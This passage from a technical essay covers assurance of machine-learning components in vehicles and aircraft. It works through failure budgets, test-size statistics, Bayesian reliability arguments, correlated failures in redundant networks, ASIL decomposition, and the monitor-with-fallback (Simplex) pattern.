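The network can miss a sign only when one is present, about twice per flight, but it can falsely detect one at any time during the taxi. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* distinguishes between continuous and discrete operation of a component when estimating failures. The sign detector needs both kinds of estimate, with a probability per sign for misses and a rate over time for false alarms.

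Suppose the network sees a phantom sign in 5 percent of images without a sign, and the aircraft taxis for ten minutes with no sign in view (invented figures). Ten minutes contain about 500 groups of 12 images. If the phantoms are independent, the confirmation threshold has these effects:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss probability per image | Expected false confirmations per flight |
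|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 9 × 10⁻² |
| 6 | 0.12 | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 7 | 0.08 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

With Pai's threshold of 6, false confirmations alone would use about 14 times the learned component's budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. A threshold of 7 would keep them within the budget but leave only 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for missing either of the two signs. The highest tolerable miss probability would then fall further, to about 0.07. These figures are still optimistic, because phantoms cluster too. A red and white advertisement that resembles a "No Entry" sign will do so in all 12 images.

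Looking at more images before deciding would reduce both kinds of error if the images were independent, but it takes time. At top taxiing speed, each additional image uses up about 1.5 metres of the distance available for braking. *A Technique for Improving Conflict Alerting Performance* describes a similar trade-off in a system that warns of other aircraft on the runway. Moving the detection boundary closer to the runway prevents some false alerts, but the crew gets a later warning when another aircraft does enter.

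### Changing inputs and unfamiliar ones

The failure probability also changes if the inputs do. An airport might replace its painted signs with illuminated ones, or an airline might move its flights from midday to sunset. These changes alter P(x) in the formula even though the network stays the same, so the old test result no longer applies.

Pai recommends describing the operational design domain carefully and stating the period for which the distribution of inputs should remain stable. The period matters because the margin is small. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the binomial formula gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, 13 times as many as before and more than three times the budget. Missed signs can also increase when the average barely changes. If low sun becomes twice as common in the clustered example above, missed signs nearly double, while the average miss probability per image rises only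 from 10 to about 11 percent.

The sum in the formula doesn't include inputs outside the operational design domain. Suppose the domain excludes snow-covered signs, but one approach in 1,000 is to such a sign, and the network misses half of them (invented figures). This adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per approach, two and a half times the whole budget, and a test set drawn from inside the domain would contain no snow-covered signs.

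Pai therefore requires the pre-processing, or the wider architecture, to ensure that the network receives only inputs from its domain. The failure probability then also depends on how reliably another component recognises and filters out snow-covered signs.

Pai would also widen the domain to include abnormal inputs, such as blurred or corrupted images, instead of treating robustness to them as a separate property. The limit of 0.124 would then have to cover errors on both ordinary and abnormal images. This would stop developers from declaring every difficult image to be outside the domain. However, someone would have to estimate how often abnormal images occur, and developers usually have the least data on them.

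## How much testing would show that the figure is met?

The sign detector on the taxiing aircraft must miss no more than one sign in 5,000. Suppose engineers film 5,000 approaches and the detector confirms every sign. A detector that misses one sign in 2,500, twice the limit, would pass this test about one time in seven, so passing is weak evidence that the detector meets the limit.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a higher p would have given less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

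| Limit | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | about 3,000 demands |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | about 15,000 approaches |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | about 300 million hours |

The last row equals about 34,000 years of non-stop driving for one car. The fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would need just over eight years.

The test is also hard to pass. A system exactly at the limit would fail three times on average during the test. To have a 95 percent chance of no failures, a system would have to be nearly 60 times better than the limit. If it fails once, the test in the first row needs about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000.

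Some systems need such high reliability that nobody could run failure-free tests for long enough to demonstrate it, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The classic statements of this limit are two papers from 1993, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini. With machine learning, engineers lose most of the established alternatives to testing, so test results matter more.

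### Estimating the error rate per image

The requirement for a single image is much looser, with at most 10 percent misses in tests and a true miss rate of at most 12.4 percent. A test will certainly contain misses, so engineers need to know how far the measured rate could be from the true one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent images needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

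Here ε is the tolerance, the largest acceptable difference between the two rates, and δ is an upper limit on the probability of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The result is 7.6 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images.

The number is so high partly because the inequality holds for any true error rate, including 50 percent, where test results vary the most. If the rate is near 10 percent, the normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, needs only about 6,800 images. The tolerance is also squared, so halving it quadruples the number of images needed.

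This makes the inequality nearly useless for rare failures. To check the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 99.9 percent confidence, engineers would need 380 million approaches. About 35,000 approaches with no missed signs would give the same confidence that the limit is met.

Pai would also use the formula to set the size of the training set. This seems wrong, because the formula holds only for a network that developers fixed before they drew the images. Training selects a network that fits the training images well, so its error rate on them is usually lower than on new images. A valid limit would have to allow for all the networks that training could have produced.

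Even for the test set, 26,393 video frames are not enough, because frames from the same approach are not independent. At 12 frames per approach, they would come from only 2,200 approaches. In the worst case, each approach counts as a single result and the tolerance grows from 0.012 to 0.042, which is wider than the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Taking one frame from each of 26,393 approaches would be safer, though approaches on the same afternoon would still share the same weather.

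Pai also cites Scheerer and others (2024), who derive lower bounds on a network's reliability from conformal prediction. This technique uses labelled examples to calibrate how often a prediction will be right. It needs no formula for the distribution of inputs, but the examples still have to represent the inputs the network receives in use.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, avoid repeated frames by counting only the image in which an object first appears. They also get more evidence from each labelled image by testing the network on many slightly altered copies. Their model divides the possible inputs into small cells and adds up the failure probability over all of them:

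P(failure) = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong.

Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the method on points in a square, which the network has to classify like red and green traffic lights. They choose the cell size first, because all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. They measure how close together points with different labels lie, which suggests a limit of 0.004013 of the square's side. They make the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells.

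Next, they estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by replacing every recorded point with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. To estimate each cell's failure probability, they draw random inputs from it and count the network's errors. If the cell contains a labelled point, that point's label counts as the correct answer. If the cell is empty, the network's majority answer counts as correct. If the cell contains points with different labels, they cautiously set its failure probability to 1. Finally, they multiply each cell's share of inputs by its failure probability, add the products and calculate an upper confidence limit.

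The network misclassified 1.8 percent of the test points, but the model's estimate of its failure probability is only 0.49 percent. Dong and colleagues see the low estimate as a sign that the network is robust to small changes, but it may instead result from the rule for empty cells. If the network gets a whole empty cell wrong, its wrong answer wins the vote and the cell appears free of errors. Dong and colleagues also assume that their data represent the inputs in use. If so, 1.8 percent is itself a fair estimate of the failure probability.

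The published upper limit, 0.4899 percent, is barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. The two figures fit the stated formula only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations. If the label is correct, the limit should be about 0.9 percent.

Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment, avoids obstacles and docks by itself. A YOLO network has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. If it misclassifies one, the vehicle might get too close to the equipment. The team collected training images in a large simulated pool and tested the vehicle in a simulated wave tank.

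Each image contains 196,608 numbers (256 by 256 pixels in three colours), which would give far too many cells to examine. Dong and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to reduce each image to 8 numbers, and they estimate the frequencies in this smaller space. They then choose recorded images at random and test the detector on copies with each pixel value changed by at most 0.06.

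The detector's average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, was 0.917 in tests. The team also tried adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. This reduced the estimated failure probability, but average precision fell to 0.854 overall and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. There was a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where adversarial training cut the estimated failure probability from 32 to 10 percent but raised the error rate on unaltered test images from 8.5 to 16 percent.

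The method therefore measures something different from ordinary test error, and its result is relevant to safety only if the altered copies resemble what the camera will see. Small random pixel changes may represent sensor noise quite well, but not a barrel seen from behind in murky water.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. The table combines two of them in the first row, and some of the examples are invented.

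| Assumption | How it could fail for the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates inputs with different correct answers, so each cell has one correct answer | New data contain a closer pair |
| The data represent the inputs in use | The sea looks different from the simulated tank |
| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It always mistakes a barrel covered in seaweed for a pipe |
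| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Changes in lighting follow a pattern |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One poor frequency estimate distorts many neighbouring cells |
| Most of the uncertainty comes from sampling only some cells | The frequency estimates are even less certain |

The vehicle also has no target figure. Dong and colleagues suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but point out that there may be little data on it. For simplicity, they removed images that showed more than one object.

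### Using evidence from before the test

Before road tests begin, a team may have simulation results, verified safety mechanisms and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results. But it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every range of failure rates. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of that distribution, and nobody can justify them all.

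In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴". The calculation then uses whichever distribution fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻³ per demand. The least favourable distribution puts 90 percent of the probability at 10⁻⁴ and the other 10 percent just above 10⁻³. A much worse system would probably have failed early in the test, but one just above the limit is hard to tell from an acceptable one. After 830 demands without a failure, the weights of the two possibilities are:

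- acceptable system: 0.9 × 0.9999⁸³⁰ ≈ 0.828
- unacceptable system: 0.1 × 0.999⁸³⁰ ≈ 0.044

The probability that the system is acceptable is 0.828 / 0.872, or 95 percent. Without prior evidence, the engineers would need about 3,000 demands. The saving depends on how confident the assessor is at the start:

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
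|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 95 percent confident beforehand needs no test, while one who is 50 percent confident needs a longer test than the simple rule requires. The two methods aren't exactly comparable, because the simple rule's 95 percent is based on how often a bad system would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular system meets the limit.

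Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe, the simple rule requires 275 million fatality-free miles. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent confident of this.

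Developers would need strong evidence to be 90 percent confident of a hundredfold improvement before the first road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from safety mechanisms simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. It seems harder to justify if safety depends on the learned component alone. Dong and colleagues offer their cell model as a source of prior evidence, but their lowest estimate for an image classifier is about two failures in 10,000 images. This form of prior evidence also can't support a claim stricter than the developers' own goal, which is 10⁻⁴ in the small example, however long the test.

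A single failure greatly increases the testing required. Suppose the assessor in the small example also rules out failure probabilities below 10⁻⁶. One failure then raises the required total from 830 demands to about 7,700. This is because the least favourable distribution now gives an acceptable system a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. A failure would be very unlikely in such a system, so observing one is strong evidence that the system is not acceptable.

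These calculations still treat the demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the probability that the system fails again immediately after a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) recommends using a model like this, which allows for dependence, as a check. If confidence hardly changes under the more general model, assuming independence did little harm, but if confidence drops, the original claim was probably too optimistic.

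### What the failure log records

Even a cautious calculation can give too much confidence if the log leaves out details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. A detailed log records which of these failures occurred, while a coarse one records only that the monitor was wrong.

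As long as nothing fails, the two logs lead to the same required number of tests. After one failure, an assessor with the coarse log can regain 95 percent confidence through further failure-free operation. An assessor who knows that the failure was a needless intervention may never regain it if they have a lower limit only for the two failure probabilities combined. In the least favourable case, an acceptable monitor fails only by not intervening, so one needless intervention means that the monitor is not acceptable. If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁵, the required number of tests is finite again.

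Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The example also shows how strongly the answer depends on beliefs about probabilities that are far too small to measure. Their reliability targets are only illustrative and are not derived from the hazards of a car.

Detailed logs are hard to produce for a system that intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts cannot tell whether braking was necessary. To label each case, they have to simulate what would have happened without it. The label then depends on the simulation, and the calculation does not allow for wrong labels.

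### Rare-event simulation and fleets

With importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for this. Suppose someone in dark clothing steps onto an unlit road once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the car hits the person in 10 of 5,000 simulated encounters (invented figures). The collision rate is 0.002 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million hours to produce as many encounters. The result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the estimate of how often such people appear, and Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models.

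Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Engineers generate random inputs, keep the 10% that come closest to causing an error, generate new inputs around those, and repeat. They can reach a probability of 10⁻⁹ in nine steps. With 1,000 inputs per step, this takes 9,000 simulations instead of billions.

Dong and colleagues used this technique on altered copies of a handwritten digit and estimated a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The same network misclassified 2.35 percent of the digits in the test set. The estimate covers only random noise added to one image, so it cannot support a claim about how the network will perform on other people's handwriting.

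A company can gather evidence by running a fleet on public roads. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's total at more than 20 million autonomous miles, under a third of the 69 million in their favourable case. A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover 69 million miles in about four months and 275 million in 15 months. The mileage is therefore achievable, but the company would be exposing the public to the cars while it gathered the evidence.

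Staged deployment can limit this exposure. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and others to use safe operation in early stages to justify later ones. If the prior evidence was wrong, fewer people are at risk when the first failures occur.

### After an update

Few companies would leave a car's software unchanged for 15 months. If the fleet of 3,000 cars gets a new version every month, each version covers only 18 million miles. Driving that far without a fatality would show only that the fatality rate is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, 15 times the rate for human drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the software version that the claim is about. It allows models of how reliability changes from version to version, but still requires some road testing of each version.

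Older evidence can count if there is reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing is needed when the old version has already completed the 69 million miles:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles for the original version because the assessor no longer has direct prior evidence that the new version meets the developers' goal, only 80 percent confidence in the comparison. An assessor with such evidence could start again and need less testing. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city.

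Retraining makes 99 percent confidence hard to justify. A programmer can correct the braking car's clean-up routine by changing a few lines, and a reviewer can check what those lines affect. Retraining can change all the network's weights at once, so a network that gets better at detecting people with wheelbarrows may get worse at detecting cyclists.

Even if the old results no longer apply, engineers can run the new sign detector on recordings of earlier approaches and count the missed signs again. They must leave out any approach that they used for retraining. Reusing recordings works less well for a new planner, because the car would have driven differently and the camera would have filmed something else.

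## Do two learned channels fail independently?

A second network might remove the need for both the strict targets and the long tests. Suppose the braking car also has a network that detects people in radar data, and brakes if either network detects someone. Each network misses one person in 1,000 (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person only once in a million encounters.

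Testing would also become much easier. Engineers need about 3 million encounters without a miss to show directly that the car misses fewer than one person in a million. They could instead show that each network misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes between 3,000 and 4,000 encounters per network. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images are needed to show that a car's perception is good enough to make it clearly safer than human drivers. Its most favourable estimates are 1.5 trillion images for a single system and 52 million for two independent ones.

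### Beta factors

Engineers have long known that duplicated hardware can fail together, for example when both copies overheat. They often describe this with a beta factor, the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, shared failures contribute 10⁻⁴ to the probability that both channels fail, and coincidences contribute less than 10⁻⁶. The second channel therefore makes a failure about ten times less likely, instead of the thousand times expected if the channels failed independently.

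A third channel hardly helps if the shared causes disable it too. Three independent channels would fail together once in a billion demands, but with β = 0.1 the rate stays at about once in 10,000. Removing shared causes is then more useful than adding channels.

Researchers usually measure the correlation ρ between the errors of learned components, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if each channel fails with a small probability p, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p². The correlation therefore has almost the same effect as a beta factor. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the gain from a second channel to a factor of about 100 and raises the number of images from 52 million to 37 billion.

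### Inputs that are hard for every version

Two channels can fail together even if their developers shared nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why with a model of separately written programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the model in detail.

The model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on x. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

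P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the probability that two programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Separately written programs will therefore almost always fail together more often than if they failed independently.

Suppose 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the remaining 1 percent causes one with a probability of 10 percent. The mean failure probability is 10⁻³, so its square is 10⁻⁶. The variance is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which brings the total to 10⁻⁴, the same as with a beta factor of 0.1. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other program fails on it with a probability of 10 percent. The result depends on how strongly the difficulty is concentrated:

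| Share of inputs that are hard | Failure probability on a hard input | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 10% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, the second version is useless. This case is the main worry with neural networks, because a person whom one network misses in fog at dusk is probably hard to detect for any network that sees the same image.

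Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody can normally estimate θ(x), because it would take many separately written programs. It is easier to estimate for learned components. A developer could train 50 networks by the same process from different starting weights and count how many fail on each test image. The counts would roughly measure difficulty, but only for images that someone has collected and labelled.

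Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two networks can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for the camera network and 1 percent are hard for the radar network, and each network fails only on its hard inputs, with probability 10 percent. If the hard inputs are the same for both, the networks fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, as before. If half of them are the same, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If none are the same, the networks never fail together.

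This is the best theoretical argument for using different sensors. But Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they warn that a different method can also be worse. If a radar network misses many more people, the extra misses could cancel out the benefit of missing different ones.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence used conventional programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two American universities worked separately to write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The 27 programs each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its results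 with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 percent of tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed in the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Each shared fault they had analysed occurred in programs from both universities.

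The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults, which weakens the objection that professionals might have made fewer mistakes in common. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

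Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems in which two of three programs had to be right were about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is weak evidence of how reliable any particular system is.

### Measurements on neural networks

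Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71. Using different architectures or different methods of setting the starting weights barely changed the correlation. Training the networks on separate images lowered it to about 0.58.

The separately trained networks were also slightly less accurate, with about 90 percent of letters right instead of 91. By the exact version of the formula, both networks were wrong on the same letter about 6.5 percent of the time, whether their training data was common or separate, so the lower correlation did not reduce shared errors. For independent networks, the figure would have been about 1 percent. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, the same calculation gives about 22 percent shared errors with common training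 data and 26 percent with separate data.

Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised networks during training for repeating each other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91 to 72 percent. A mild penalty raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5 to almost 94.5 percent.

The networks shared their most confident errors. The correlation was close to 1 on the letters where both networks had the highest confidence, and between 0.25 and 0.45 on the eighth with the lowest. Some of the confident errors may be correct answers to wrongly labelled images. The others are a serious problem for a car that compares two networks, because both give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

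Giving networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation more. When five networks were each given three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even the lowest correlation they observed would reduce the amount of test data by a factor of ten at most. Different viewing angles only roughly approximate the physical differences between a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), so the result does not directly apply to those sensors.

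Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared the two kinds of redundancy in a driving simulator. In one design, up to five different networks examined the image from one camera. In the other, one network examined the images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The table gives the share of detections that every version got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections:

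| Number of versions | Different networks, one camera | One network, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

If two detectors each had an error rate of 19.4 percent and failed independently, both would be wrong at the same time in about 4 percent of cases. The pair of different networks had more than twice that rate of shared errors, and the pair of cameras had about four times that rate.

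Here different networks helped more than different views. This seems to contradict the digit experiment, but there each network had learned its own viewing angle, while here the cameras were close together and fed the same network. Moving a camera slightly leaves most of the causes of an error in place. The choice of networks also mattered, since two YOLO detectors shared 15.5 percent of errors, while one of them paired with FCOS, which has a different architecture, shared only 7.8 percent.

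These percentages are also the upper limit for any voting rule, because a vote cannot recover an answer that no version gave. In practice, voting achieved much less. The best voting rule for four networks had an average precision of 0.609, compared with 0.588 for the best single network. After Nagao and Machida added a fifth, weaker network, every voting rule did worse than the best network alone.

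### Large language models

Developers also have large language models check one another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60 percent of the time in the 71-model collection, where random choice would give 33 percent, and 42 percent of the time in the 349-model collection, where it would give 13 percent.

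Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because errors they shared with it counted as correct.

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how often comparing their answers would miss a joint failure, not how often joint failures happen. When both channels are wrong, a comparison can raise an alarm only if their answers differ. Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, because a tempting wrong answer could attract people and models alike.

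Other tests have also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on 568 forecasts, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

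Results for programs written by AI are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and others in which a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites Nogueira and others, who found that combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines such a ratio, "redundancy effectiveness", as the actual gain in reliability divided by the gain expected from independent versions. The ratio can look reassuring when failures are rare. With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, two channels achieve 90 percent of the expected gain, yet they fail together 100 times as often as independent channels would. The probability of a joint failure is therefore more useful for safety work.

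### Searching for shared causes

Dependent failure analysis is a systematic search for causes that could make several channels fail together. In part 9 of ISO 26262, ISO (2018) sets out requirements for it in cars. *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of online notes on the standard, describes the method as identifying what could start a shared failure, how it would reach both channels and what would stop it. For the car with a camera network and a radar network, a checklist might look like this (the examples are invented):

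| Shared cause | How both networks could miss a person | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All recordings come from one city in summer | Separate recordings from other places and seasons |
| Labels | One set of instructions tells annotators to skip people on scooters | Separate instructions and annotators |
| Pre-trained weights | Both networks start from the same model and keep its weaknesses | Different starting models |
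| Sensors | A knock to a shared bracket tilts the camera and the radar | Separate mountings |
| Weather | Heavy rain degrades both signals | Lower speed in heavy rain |
| Power | One supply feeds both channels | Second supply |
| Compiler | The program that converts the networks for the chip introduces the same error in both | Different compilers, or comparison with the original networks |

Some of these causes are easy to miss on an architecture diagram. Two networks from different suppliers may look separate even if both suppliers started from the same public model. Engineers therefore need to know how each supplier trained its network.

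The analysis works well for disproving independence, since finding one shared cause is enough. It can also justify a design change, such as separate mountings for the sensors. But clearing every entry on the checklist doesn't prove that the channels are independent, because some inputs are hard for both channels. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van may be hidden from the camera and the radar until the last moment, even if their networks share no training data, weights or hardware.

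Engineers can measure the dependence by running both channels on the same encounters and counting joint misses. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a joint miss show with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is at most one in 10,000. Showing a rate of at most one in a million takes 3 million encounters, and the second channel was supposed to make a test of that size unnecessary. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the highest reliability levels.

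### Splitting an integrity level

In ASIL decomposition, carmakers can divide a safety requirement between two channels and give each a lower integrity level, for example by replacing one ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the channels must be sufficiently independent, and that otherwise both keep the original level.

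Supporters of decomposition can argue that it makes a strict requirement achievable, since developing two networks to a moderate standard is easier than developing one to the highest. Different sensors also have different weaknesses, and the results of Littlewood and Miller's model are more favourable in that situation. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending dependent failure analysis to the technical shortcomings of sensors and algorithms, so that the case for independence would cover these as well as broken parts and programming errors.

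The main counterargument is that ISO 26262 does not cover performance insufficiencies, so two networks could each meet every ASIL B requirement and still miss the same person in a rain cape. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to make the related argument that weaknesses in AI perception can be dangerous even in components classed as QM, a grade below ASIL A that requires only ordinary quality management.

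Aircraft makers have been cautious about relying on software diversity. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used differently written software versions in the A320 family, but that certification did not depend on them. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

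Splitting the level seems defensible for hardware faults and for the conventional software around the networks, provided a dependent failure analysis supports it. It is much harder to defend for performance insufficiencies. The measured correlations make independence a poor default assumption, but they don't give a beta factor for a real camera and radar, because they come mostly from small networks, simulated driving and question-answering.

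A second network can still be worth having if the engineers claim only the gain they have measured on joint tests. Suppose their tests show that the networks share at most a tenth of their misses. To meet a target of one missed person in a million, each network may miss no more than about one in 100,000, rather than the one in 1,000 that would be allowed if they failed independently.

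## How much safety does a monitor with a fallback add?

A second network has to detect the same people as the first, and it may miss the same ones. A monitor's task is easier because it only has to recognise when the first network's output is unsafe. The fallback's task is also easier because it only has to keep the car safe and doesn't have to get it to its destination.

Lui Sha developed this pattern, the Simplex architecture, for control systems, where engineers used it to try out new controllers without endangering the machine. It is also called "doer and checker", "safety cage" and "safety bag". The pattern is attractive for learned components because engineers might not have to show that the network is safe. They would treat it as a black box and verify only the monitor and the fallback, which are small conventional programs.

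### Moving the safety requirement

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, list three claims that engineers have to support when they put AI in charge of a system and keep the old control program as the fallback:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The fallback can keep the system safe from the state in which it takes over.
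3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

The first claim includes a deadline. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 50 km/h and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². It needs about 16 metres to stop, and it travels almost 5 metres more while the monitor waits for ten frames. If the person is 18 metres away when the network starts to miss them, the monitor will raise a correct alarm but the car will still hit the person, so the failure counts as uncovered.

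The second claim depends on the surroundings as well as the fallback program. A full stop is usually safe in a car park, but may not be on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The third claim fails if the network and the fallback share a power supply, or if they share a computer that the network can overload.

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) add that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise the monitor and the complex component share responsibility for meeting the safety requirements.

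### Calculating the remaining risk

Let λ be the network's rate of dangerous failures and c the coverage, the share of those failures that the monitor catches in time. The rate that remains is

R = λ(1 − c)

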